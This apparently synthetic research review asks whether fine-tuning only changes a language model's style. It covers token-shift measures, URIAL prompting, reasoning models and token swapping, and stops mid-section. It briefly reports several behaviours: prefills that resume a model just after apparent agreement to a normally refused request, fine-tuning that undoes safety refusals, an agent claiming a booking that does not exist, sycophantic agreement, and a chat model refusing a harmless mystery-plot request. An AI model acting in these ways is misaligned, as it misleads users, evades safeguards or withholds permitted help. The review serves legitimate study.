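# Does fine-tuning change only a language model's style? Evidence from jailbreaks, mid-response refusals, tool calls and long agent runs

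## What does it mean to say that fine-tuning mostly changes style?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, usually a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities are its next-token distribution. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability is on "Paris", while after "My favourite city is", it is spread over many names. To produce a whole answer, software repeatedly picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each token the model produces therefore affects the distributions for all later ones.

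Developers train such a model in two main phases. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A base model continues the text it is given, so when that text is a question, it may repeat the question, make up further questions, add background or give a poor answer, as Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) observed in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*.

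Fine-tuning, which many papers call post-training or alignment, turns the base model into an assistant. Current pipelines often have three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with good responses. The model learns to predict the tokens of the response, so the objective is the same as in pre-training and only the text differs.
- Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. Training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. An older version first trains a separate model to score responses, then trains the assistant to earn high scores.
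- Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards lets the model write its own attempts at, say, a maths problem. A fixed rule marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out whether a model trained on a given text, uses the same three stages in the same order as Olmo 3.

### The thousand-example result

The best-known version of the idea that fine-tuning mostly changes style is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* in May 2023. It holds that nearly all of a model's knowledge and abilities come from pre-training, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use when responding to people. On this view, a base model can already produce helpful answers, along with forum quarrels and encyclopaedia entries, and fine-tuning only selects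 which kind of text comes out. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and responses (about 750,000 tokens), without preference training or reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote or edited the rest in a uniform, helpful tone. Crowd workers then compared the new model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. In a separate test on a smaller model, training sets up to 16 times larger did not improve quality scores.

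This evidence is old and narrow. The comparisons measured which chat reply people preferred, and GPT-4 won 57% of its comparisons with LIMA. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and Zhou and colleagues warned that an adversarial prompt could often lead to a weak response.

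Fine-tuning has also grown much larger. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists about 2.3 million supervised examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts for one 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes much of its model's performance to more computation during fine-tuning and to large-scale training on tool-use tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports spending $2.6 million on reinforcement learning alone, during which the model's score on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. A result from fine-tuning on a thousand chat examples may not apply to this kind of training.

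### Three claims under one name

People who say that fine-tuning is superficial usually mean that it changes few tokens, that those tokens are stylistic, and that the changes are therefore unimportant. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, but the three are easy to treat as one. For example, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) moves in a few lines from the idea that alignment alters style rather than capability to the findings that changes concentrate in early tokens (a pattern known, for safety training, as shallow safety alignment) and in stylistic markers.

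Counting how many tokens change gives good evidence that fine-tuning changes few of them. Lin and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned models on the same text and found that the fine-tuned model's chosen token was also the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions. The share depends on the training method, though. *Sparse but Critical*, by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026), found almost no difference at more than 83% of positions after one kind of reinforcement learning and more than 98% after another, while supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed noticeably more. Some of the agreement may also come from how the base model was trained. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into the late stages of base training, so a modern base model has already seen a good deal of assistant-like text.

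Whether the changed tokens are stylistic depends on how researchers sort them. Lin and colleagues sorted them mostly by appearance. Their stylistic group includes "However" and "Here", which do look like matters of tone, but also words related to refusal and safety, such as "cannot" and "sorry". They wrote that models learn some of these words to avoid harmful or inaccurate output, which is more than a change in tone. The same word can also serve different purposes depending on where it appears. The Qwen team found "the" among the most frequent tokens at strongly changed positions, although the two models hardly differed at most of its occurrences.

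The claim that the changes are unimportant has the weakest support, because counting the changed tokens or labelling them as stylistic cannot establish it. Swapping tokens between models tests it more directly. The Qwen team let a base model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest, and took a token from the reinforcement-trained model only where the two models disagreed strongly. Fewer than 40 substitutions per solution raised accuracy from about 8% to about 25%, the level of the trained model. When the trained model wrote the solutions instead, about 30 substitutions from the base model lowered its accuracy to 8%. Many of the swapped tokens would look interchangeable to a human reader. The base model supplied more than 96% of each improved solution, which fits the idea that ability comes from pre-training, but the change in accuracy does not fit the idea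 that small changes are unimportant.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, calling the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". When they fine-tuned base models on growing numbers of maths and reasoning examples, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. They also trained one model on LIMA's 1,000 chat examples and another on 1,000 maths examples. The chat-trained model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths-trained model 46.5%, yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the chat-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time. This casts doubt on the original evidence, which rested on preference judgements, because a judge can reward the style of an answer and miss that it is wrong.

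Fine-tuning also changes substance outside maths. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks sycophantic agreement, the tendency to side with whatever the user says, through the training stages of Olmo 3. The rate more than doubled after preference training and stayed high after reinforcement learning. It is hard to describe agreement with a mistaken user as a matter of format.

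### How much information does fine-tuning add?

Part of the dispute is about words. "Knowledge", "capability" and "format" had no agreed definitions, so one researcher could call better reasoning a new ability and another could call it easier access to an old one. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to fix this with a quantity that they call task complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. Write T for the task, δ for the target score and θ for the weights of a pre-trained model. The complexity of the task given the model is then

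C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, with access to θ, ≥ δ }

The program P can run the model, and the model's size doesn't count towards P's length. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks would need a very long program if written from scratch, but only a short one if the program can run a pre-trained model.

No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones, each of which sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest. They tried packing compressed examples into a prompt, fine-tuning on a compressed set of examples, and storing a small set of extra weights. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, the unadapted models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, roughly half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%, and most of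 those bits were the script that loads and runs the model. The best scores on instruction following required about 1.25 megabytes. Overall, they found that a few kilobytes can be enough to adapt a pre-trained model to strong performance, whereas pre-training uses terabytes of text.

This partly answers Raghavendra and colleagues. The definition includes a target score, so the same task can require a short program at 72% and a long one at 95%, and continued improvement with more data no longer contradicts the hypothesis. However, this gives the hypothesis a less clear boundary. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how high a score, for adaptation to count as superficial, and instead report the full trade-off between program length and score.

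They also measured how fine-tuning changes that trade-off. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. Afterwards, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. Fine-tuning had made strong performance much easier to reach, but its data included GSM8K training examples, which could explain some of the drop in program length.

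None of this measures whether the added information is harmless or cosmetic. Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit, whether the options are "Hi" and "Hello" or "approve" and "refuse". If pre-training has already made a base model able to produce both a refusal and a set of dangerous instructions, very little added information is needed to make it favour one over the other. Vergara-Browne and colleagues keep the amount of information separate from the question of safety. They write that models are "adapted" to a task, rather than "aligned", to avoid confusion with work on AI safety. They also suggest applying their measure to unsafe tasks. If access to a model's weights greatly shortens the program for a dangerous task, releasing those weights makes the task easier.

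### Prefills, tool calls and trajectories

The claim that fine-tuning mostly changes style came from chat, where a user sends a prompt, the model writes an answer, and a person or another model judges it. Language models are now also used in settings that fit this description less well.

A prefill is text placed at the start of a model's response, which the model must then continue. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefills to customers for ordinary purposes, such as skipping a preamble or forcing a data format. Claude models from version 4.6 on do not support them, as the software company Agno noted in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), but anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can still use them. In the chat comparisons by Lin and colleagues, the fine-tuned model had chosen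 every earlier token of the answer itself. A prefill can instead start the model partway through an answer that it would almost never have begun, for instance just after it has apparently agreed to a request that it normally refuses. Agreement between two models on answers the fine-tuned model began itself is therefore weak evidence about how they behave after such a prefill.

A tool call is structured output that makes outside software act, typically the name of a function with its arguments. LIMA had no tools. When asked to order a pizza, it wrote a placeholder where a link should have been and explained that it could not place the order. An agent, a model that works through tools, can place it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, gives the example of a customer-service agent that must verify a customer's identity and then call a refund function with an amount of no more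 than 100. Very little in a tool call could count as tone. The program that receives this one would pay out a different sum if the amount had an extra digit, but a polite opening would make no difference.

A trajectory is the whole record of an agent's run: its reasoning, text, tool calls and the results that come back. Anthropic distinguishes this record from the outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, and a reader who judged only the closing message would count the run as a success. A trajectory also contains text that neither the base nor the fine-tuned model would have written, because web pages, files and error messages come in throughout the run. Mistakes can compound, since each action changes the situation the agent faces next. If fine-tuning altered one token choice in twenty, a 200-token chat answer would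 contain about ten altered choices and a 100,000-token run about 5,000. Any of these might lead the agent to open a different file or call a different tool, which would change what it reads afterwards.

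## How is the shift measured, and what did the first studies find?

Figures such as one altered token in twenty come from a method that Lin and colleagues introduced in December 2023. They take an answer that the fine-tuned model has written and check, at every position, how highly the base model ranks the same token. The procedure has four steps:

1. The fine-tuned model answers a request q by greedy decoding, which means that it always takes its most probable next token. Call the tokens of its answer o₁, o₂ and so on.
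2. At each position t, the base model receives the request and all the earlier tokens of that answer. This context is x_t = (q, o₁, …, o_{t−1}).
3. The base model's next-token distribution puts every token in the vocabulary in order, from most to least probable.
4. The place of o_t in that order is its base rank, η_t.

As a formula,

η_t = 1 + (number of tokens v for which P_base(v | x_t) > P_base(o_t | x_t))

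The base rank sorts positions into three classes:

- Unshifted: η_t = 1. Both models have the same first choice.
- Marginal: 1 < η_t ≤ 3. The base model has the token in second or third place, so it could easily produce it when sampling.
- Shifted: η_t > 3. The base model is unlikely to produce the token.

Base rank depends on a single token. KL divergence compares the two distributions over the whole vocabulary:

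KL_t = Σ_v P_ft(v | x_t) · ln [ P_ft(v | x_t) / P_base(v | x_t) ]

Here P_ft is the fine-tuned model's distribution. The sum is zero when the two distributions are identical, and large when the fine-tuned model assigns a high probability to a token to which the base model assigns a very low probability.

Other researchers use variants of KL divergence, so figures from different papers are not directly comparable. KL divergence has no upper limit and changes if the two models are swapped in the formula, so *Sparse but Critical* uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each model from the midpoint between them and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, compare only the fine-tuned model's ten most probable tokens, because pre-trained models give a lot of probability to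 common filler words.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the fine-tuned model answers "Sure! The capital of Australia is Canberra." The values below are invented.

| Position | Chosen token | Base model's first choice | Base rank | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sure | The | 14 | Shifted |
| 2 | ! | , | 2 | Marginal |
| 3 | The | The | 1 | Unshifted |
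| 4 | capital | capital | 1 | Unshifted |
| 5 | of | of | 1 | Unshifted |
| 6 | Australia | Australia | 1 | Unshifted |
| 7 | is | is | 1 | Unshifted |
| 8 | Canberra | Canberra | 1 | Unshifted |
| 9 | . | . | 1 | Unshifted |

Seven of the nine positions (78%) are unshifted. The only shifted token is a pleasantry, and the fact the user asked for is at an unshifted position.

To get the KL divergence at position 1, suppose the fine-tuned model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90, "The" 0.08 and everything else 0.02, while the base model gives them 0.01, 0.60 and 0.39. Treating "everything else" as one token,

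KL₁ = 0.90 ln(0.90/0.01) + 0.08 ln(0.08/0.60) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.39) ≈ 3.83 nats

Suppose that at position 8 the fine-tuned model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95, "Sydney" 0.03 and everything else 0.02, while the base model gives them 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. The same sum is about 0.41 nats, which is much smaller, and the base rank is 1, so the position counts as unshifted. But when sampling, the base model would answer "Sydney" 35% of the time and the fine-tuned model only 3% of the time, so fine-tuning would have made the answer far more reliable.

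Base rank can also make a small difference look larger than it is. In an example from Lin and colleagues, Llama-2-Chat described the creators of Superman as comic book "artists", giving that word a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%. The base model gave "writers" 58% and ranked "artists" third with 13%, so the position was marginal. If the fine-tuned model's probabilities had been a few points different, "writers" would have come first and the position would have been unshifted.

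### Few shifted positions, most of them early

Lin and colleagues ran the comparison on 1,000 requests. Llama 2 7B and its chat version agreed at 77.7% of positions when only unshifted positions were counted, and at 92.2% when marginal ones were included. The researchers compared three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and put the shifted share at 5 to 7% in each. One pair was Llama 2 and Llama-2-Chat, which was trained on human feedback. The other two were Llama 2 with Vicuna and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had only supervised fine-tuning.

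The shift was greatest at the start of an answer. As the answer went on, KL divergence fell and the base model gave the chosen tokens increasing probability. Soon after the fifth token, the chosen token's average rank in the base model's predictions was below 5. Models trained by reinforcement learning on maths show a similar but less regular pattern. In *Sparse but Critical*, average divergence was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose a little at the end, where a model formats its final answer and stops. Within individual solutions, divergence spiked sharply throughout.

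Averages by position need care because only long answers have late positions. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025), which applies the same three classes to reasoning, therefore divides each position by the length of the text.

The words that Lin and colleagues found most often at shifted positions have several jobs:

- "Thank", "Hello", "Great" and "glad" make for a courteous opening.
- "Here", "To", "including" and "1" help to organise the answer, often by introducing a list.
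- "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", leads into a closing reminder.
- "However", "Instead", "cannot", "sorry" and "apolog" tend to come with warnings, corrections and refusals.

By contrast, in an answer about the Chihuahua, the breed's name, weight and length were mostly at unshifted positions. Lin and colleagues took this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, although the last group of words fits it poorly.

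### Replacing fine-tuning with a prompt

If fine-tuning mostly adds a style, then a base model shown examples of that style in its prompt should respond in much the same way as a fine-tuned one. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment"), which leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts the same 1,011-token prompt before every request. The prompt contains general instructions for a helpful and honest assistant, followed by three sample questions with answers. The researchers wrote the answers in the style of a chat assistant, with a friendly opening, numbered points where they suited the question and a closing summary. One sample question is a harmful request, which the answer refuses while offering a constructive suggestion.

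GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary requests on five qualities, including helpfulness and factual accuracy. ChatGPT graded the safety of the answers to 200 harmful requests. Average scores out of 5 were as follows.

| Base model | With URIAL | Official fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Llama 2 7B averaged only 2.90 with a plain question-and-answer template. Its safety score was 1.57 with that template, 4.29 with URIAL, and 4.97 with eight examples. Human annotators compared pairs of answers for the two stronger base models. They called more than 70% of the pairs ties and preferred URIAL in about two thirds of the rest.

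These results are good evidence that a base model can already do much of what people want from a chat assistant. Some individual answers are harder to explain as changes in style alone, because they differ in substance. The fine-tuned Mistral model wrongly stated that Facebook had not changed its company name, while the base model with URIAL answered correctly. Llama-2-Chat 70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. Lin and colleagues took these as signs that fine-tuning can cause forgetting and excessive caution. They also warned that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need fine-tuning.

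Later tests were less favourable to URIAL. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) compared base models using URIAL with their official fine-tuned versions on MT-Bench, a benchmark that asks a question and then a follow-up. Only 8% of the original test requests had come from MT-Bench. URIAL had the lower average score in all nine comparisons. It scored higher on the first question with two models, Llama 2 70B and the first version of Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested. The gap was often much wider on the follow-up. With URIAL, the base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 out of 10 on first questions and 5.04 on follow-ups, while the fine-tuned GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03.

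Part of this gap came from the prompt, because URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added them, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, and then to 6.71 with a further set of examples. The fine-tuned version scored 7.73. Adding more single-question examples helped at first, but scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples.

They also found that URIAL contributed less to the original success than it had seemed to. With Lin and colleagues' decoding settings, which always take the most probable token and penalise repetition, the second version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first questions without any examples, and URIAL raised this only to 7.00. When Zhao and colleagues made the sampling more random, the base model's score depended heavily on the settings, but the fine-tuned model's barely changed. Comparing only the most probable tokens can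 easily miss this benefit of fine-tuning, because two models can have the same top token but differ greatly in how often they would sample a bad one.

Llama 3.1 8B learned more than tone from the examples. With three correct examples, it scored 6.95 on first questions. When Zhao and colleagues paired each sample question with the answer to a different question of the same type, which kept the style appropriate, it scored 6.26, almost the same as with no examples.

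### Trying to isolate the superficial part

URIAL shows how far one prompt can go, but a weak result might only mean that the prompt was poor. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the superficial part of fine-tuning more directly. A language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h_t, and a final layer, W, then turns h_t into a score for every token. Chen and colleagues left everything before the final layer as it was in the base model and trained only an adjustment to that layer:

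adjusted scores = (W_base + ΔW) · h_t

They chose ΔW to minimise the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model's next-token distributions. The adjustment can change which words the model favours, but not how the earlier layers process the text. They use the term "superficial knowledge" for whatever the adjustment reproduces.

They tested this on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, with Llama-2-Chat as the fine-tuned model. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the base models gave harmful responses 66% and 80% of the time. The adjustment reduced both rates to zero, the same as the chat models. It recovered 78% of fine-tuning's improvement on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, but only 58% on grade-school maths.

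The adjustment also worked best over roughly the first ten tokens of an answer, where the base and chat models differed most. It brought the KL divergence between them close to zero there, but more of the difference remained in later tokens.

One maths question, about the total cost of some pastries, shows a remaining gap between the two models that has nothing to do with style. The adjusted base model copied the chat model's orderly layout and worked out the three amounts correctly, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model wrote the correct total, $694. Even given the chat model's working up to the first digit of the total, the unadjusted base model would have written 8 instead of 6.

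The safety result should be read cautiously because Chen and colleagues trained the adjustment on questions from the same four benchmarks they used for testing, and the harmful requests were direct and came before the model had begun a response. More importantly, "superficial" here describes where in the network the change takes place. An adjustment to the final layer can still greatly change what a model does, by switching it from harmful answers to refusals. In another experiment, further fine-tuning raised Llama-2-Chat's rate of harmful responses from 0 to 96%, and attaching a similar small module lowered it to 8%.

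A later comparison of models' internal activations gives another reason to distinguish where fine-tuning changes a model from what effect the change has. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the superficial alignment hypothesis holds for how a model represents a text, but not for the model as a whole. In Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 Think, fine-tuning reduced the information available at the position where the model gives its answer.

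### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

The early studies looked at chat models. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar comparison to a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. The researchers had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model solve problems and counted how often a 1.5-billion-parameter model would have chosen a different token. They counted any difference in first choice, so their figures include marginal as well as shifted positions.

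When the small model was a base model or an ordinary chat model, the disagreement rate first fell to about 0.2, as the chat studies would suggest, then rose to about 0.3 and stayed there. Much of the disagreement was at the start of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Li and colleagues described these words as stylistic, but concluded from the lasting disagreement that reasoning is "not as superficial as instruction-following".

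The two models differed greatly in size, which could itself cause disagreement. But a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on similar data disagreed with the large model much less from the start, which suggests that training explains a good part of the gap. If a word like "wait" leads a model to check its work and find an error, its effect goes well beyond tone. Li and colleagues could keep 86 to 100% of the large model's performance while having it write mainly the openings of sentences.

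Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, avoided the problem of size by training the same 14-billion-parameter base model in two ways on the same maths questions. One version learned from solutions written by a larger model (supervised fine-tuning), and the other was rewarded for correct final answers (reinforcement learning). Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose by similar amounts, from 13.0% to 52.0% with supervised fine-tuning and to 55.7% with reinforcement learning. But supervised fine-tuning caused a much larger KL divergence and larger changes in rank, both on maths and on other tasks.

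The larger shift came with lower scores on tasks outside reasoning. The average across four such benchmarks fell from 45.7 to 21.1 after supervised fine-tuning, but rose to 53.2 after reinforcement learning. Factual recall can suffer too. Ye and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on 1,920 factual questions performed up to 14% worse than models fine-tuned on 240. As the training set grew, KL divergence from the pre-trained model first fell and then rose sharply, and performance worsened as it rose. The size of the shift is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned, since some of the shift can reflect damage.

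*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used the original three classes to compare supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the average. The training problems were programming puzzles rewritten as everyday stories.

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
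|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The figures for supervised fine-tuning are close to those for chat models in 2023. GRPO shifted only about one position in 500, yet its gains were often larger than those from supervised fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B's average score on general reasoning benchmarks rose from 60.2 to 61.7 with supervised fine-tuning and to 63.8 with GRPO. Zhang and colleagues read the shifted words as evidence that the two methods teach different things. They took the words shifted by supervised fine-tuning, such as "requested", "allowed", "algorithm" and "grid", mostly as signs of the training text's style, and associated those shifted by GRPO, such as "count", "sum" and "determined", with reasoning.

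The experiments started from Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and a distilled DeepSeek model. All three had already been fine-tuned, so they weren't strictly base models, and the table leaves out whatever that earlier training changed. The shift after GRPO is small partly because the model learns from its own attempts and is penalized for moving far from its starting point.

### Limits of the method

A small share of shifted positions doesn't show that training changed only style. *ADEPT* (2025) applied the same classes to continual pre-training, in which a model trains on more text, usually to learn about a new field. When training could change all the weights, 5.61% of positions were shifted in one comparison and 4.37% in another. Those shares are about as low as for chat fine-tuning, which has a very different purpose.

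The method also has the base model predict each token from the text the fine-tuned model has already written. By position 50, that text has settled the opening, the layout and any decision to help or refuse, and the base model only has to continue. This probably explains part of the fall in shift over the course of an answer. It also means that the two models could agree on most tokens in this test and still write different answers on their own. If the base model agreed at 77.7% of positions, independently each time, it would reproduce the first ten tokens of an answer only about 8% of the time. After its first different token, it would be writing another answer, and the comparison doesn't show how that answer would continue.

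The two models were also given slightly different text. Lin and colleagues used each fine-tuned model's official chat format, which for Llama-2-Chat included instructions to be helpful, respectful and safe. The base model received a plain question-and-answer template. Some of the measured difference may therefore come from the instructions, particularly for words of caution and refusal.

Four fifths of the 1,000 requests were ordinary, so an average over all of them can hide a much larger shift on the harmful ones. If answers were equally long, an overall shifted share of 7.8% could mean 5% on ordinary requests and 19% on harmful ones. Studies of safety training therefore measure KL divergence on harmful answers separately.

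Finally, sorting words by appearance takes a lot of judgement. In Zhang and colleagues' lists, "grid" and "algorithm" could just as well be essential to a puzzle about grids, and "determined" could be a turn of phrase.

Lists of frequent words are also biased towards style. "However" can appear at a shifted position in hundreds of answers, while a particular name, date or amount may do so only once. Such a list would leave out the digit that distinguished $694 from $894 in the pastry problem, even though that digit determined whether the answer was right.

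## Can a token that looks stylistic decide what the model does?

Lin and colleagues classed tokens mainly by how they look. Another way is to class them by their effect. A token is consequential if replacing it changes what the rest of the output says or does, whatever the token looks like.

The two methods can disagree in either direction. "However" and "Therefore" are ordinary linking words, but replacing the first with the second in medical advice can turn a warning into a recommendation. A character's name in a story looks like content, but the story may continue much the same with a different name.

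*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) hypothesizes that replacing one token with a probable alternative can greatly change the text that follows. The informative alternatives are those the model could easily have sampled, because almost any text would change course if someone forced in an unlikely word such as "coconut". The researchers expected most such replacements to change only surface features, and a few to send the text in a different direction.

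The effect of a replacement can be written as a difference between two probabilities. Take a context x_t, the chosen token a, an alternative b and an outcome Y, such as "the final answer is correct" or "the model refuses":

effect_t(a, b) = P(Y | x_t, a) − P(Y | x_t, b)

To estimate a token's effect on an outcome, researchers put the token and an alternative in the same position, let the model finish the output many times from each, and compare how often the outcome occurs. The result depends on the context, the alternative, the model that continues the text and the outcome being measured. Two occurrences of "the" can therefore have very different effects, and a label based only on the word can't distinguish them.

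A token's appearance could still be a useful guide if stylistic words rarely changed what the model does. Testing this requires replacing the words.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples from grade-school maths. The researchers weakened a direction in the internal activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that makes the model favour generally common words. On each problem, the original and altered models wrote the same text up to a single token, where the original model chose a comma, a full stop or "The". It then left out a fact from the problem: the host of a birthday party, the ten copies of a manuscript or a period of 24 weeks. The altered model chose "invited", "one" or "Each", kept the fact and reached the right answer. These are illustrations, not a controlled test, because the alteration also affected every later token.

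### Words such as "wait" and "therefore"

Reasoning models use many words that carry no facts, so they are useful for comparing how a word looks with what it does. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured how probable different words were at the start of a new paragraph in correct and incorrect solutions. In a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, "Wait" had an average probability of 15.4% in correct solutions and 25.8% in incorrect ones. For "Therefore", the figures were 4.1% and 1.6%. "The" was more probable in this model's correct solutions, but in QwQ-32B it was more probable in incorrect ones.

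These are correlations, and a hard problem could cause both more hesitation and more errors. The probability of the correct answer often jumps at one point in a solution. Hwang and colleagues also found that "wait" tends to introduce a change of approach or a further thought before the jump, and a check on an answer the model has already reached after it.

Stopping a model from producing the words gives more direct evidence, but the results conflict. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimated how much information a model's internal state at each step contained about the correct answer. This information rose sharply at no more than 5% of steps, mostly at words such as "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore". When they suppressed these words, models did significantly worse on reasoning problems. Suppressing the same number of randomly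 chosen tokens had little effect.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports a similar experiment with a different result. The researchers penalised a list of words, including "wait", "hmm", "however" and "but". Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, barely changed at any level of difficulty, and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter.

Differences in the models, the word lists and the method of suppression may explain part of the conflict. A model that can't write "wait" may also introduce a check of its work with another phrase. In that case, the check would be important regardless of which word introduced it. A list of words can't show whether the model has such a substitute.

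Researchers may choose which words to study based on what looks important to people. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) gave models personal stories to judge, sometimes adding a suggestion that the story's author was in the wrong. It then scored how strongly each token was linked to the resulting change in behaviour. The tokens that most often scored highly were mostly whitespace, punctuation and words from the question. Words such as "Analyze" and "answer", which a reader might expect to matter, were not among them. Indents scored highly most often, with 29.5% of them in the top 5% of scores, about six times the rate expected by chance. However, these scores are only estimates, and a high one doesn't prove that replacing an indent would change the verdict.

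### How a few positions can hold most of the difference

Small differences at individual tokens add up over an output, and a rule for KL divergence describes exactly how. It follows in three steps:

1. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.
2. The logarithm of a product is a sum. The log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for an output is therefore the sum of the log ratios for its tokens.
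3. Averaging over outputs sampled from the fine-tuned model turns each log ratio into a KL divergence.

The result is the chain rule:

KL(whole outputs) = E [ KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_T ]

Here E is the average over outputs sampled from the fine-tuned model, and T is the length of an output. The divergence between whole outputs is the expected sum of the per-token divergences. This rule applies to sampled outputs, but Lin and colleagues used one greedy answer per request. Adding up their divergences would give the sum for that one answer, which may differ from the average.

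Suppose an output has 1,000 tokens, and the models diverge by 0.001 nats at 990 of them and by 2 nats at the other 10.

| Positions | Divergence at each | Sum | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 0.001 nats | 0.99 nats | about 5% |
| 10 | 2 nats | 20 nats | about 95% |
| 1,000 | | 20.99 nats | 100% |

About 95% of the total comes from 1% of the positions, so a chart of all the positions would show almost perfect agreement. But with a total of 20.99 nats, the fine-tuned model's output is typically about 1.3 billion times less likely under the base model than under the fine-tuned model. Without the ten large divergences, it would be about 2.7 times less likely. Fine-tuning can therefore leave most positions almost unchanged and still lead to an output that the base model would almost never write.

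*Sparse but Critical*, which includes a proof of the chain rule, also uses it to work out what happens when two models write an output together. Suppose the trained model supplies the next token wherever the KL divergence is above a threshold ε, and the base model supplies all the others. Then

KL(mixed outputs from the trained model's outputs) ≤ ε × (expected number of tokens from the base model)

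If the figures in the example also held for the mixed text, then with a threshold of 0.001 the trained model would generate ten tokens, and the remaining divergence would be at most 0.99 nats. Those few tokens could be enough to make the base model's outputs very similar to the trained model's.

The chain rule measures how easily one could tell the two models' outputs apart, but not whether the difference matters. All ten large divergences might be choices between dashes and bullet points, so researchers still have to replace the tokens and see whether the outcome changes.

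### Swapping tokens between models

The Qwen Pilot Team did this on a large scale with the base model Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems. SimpleRL, the method used for one version, penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and it left more than 98% of positions almost unchanged. DAPO, used for the other, drops that penalty and allows larger increases in a token's probability, and it left more than 83% almost unchanged.

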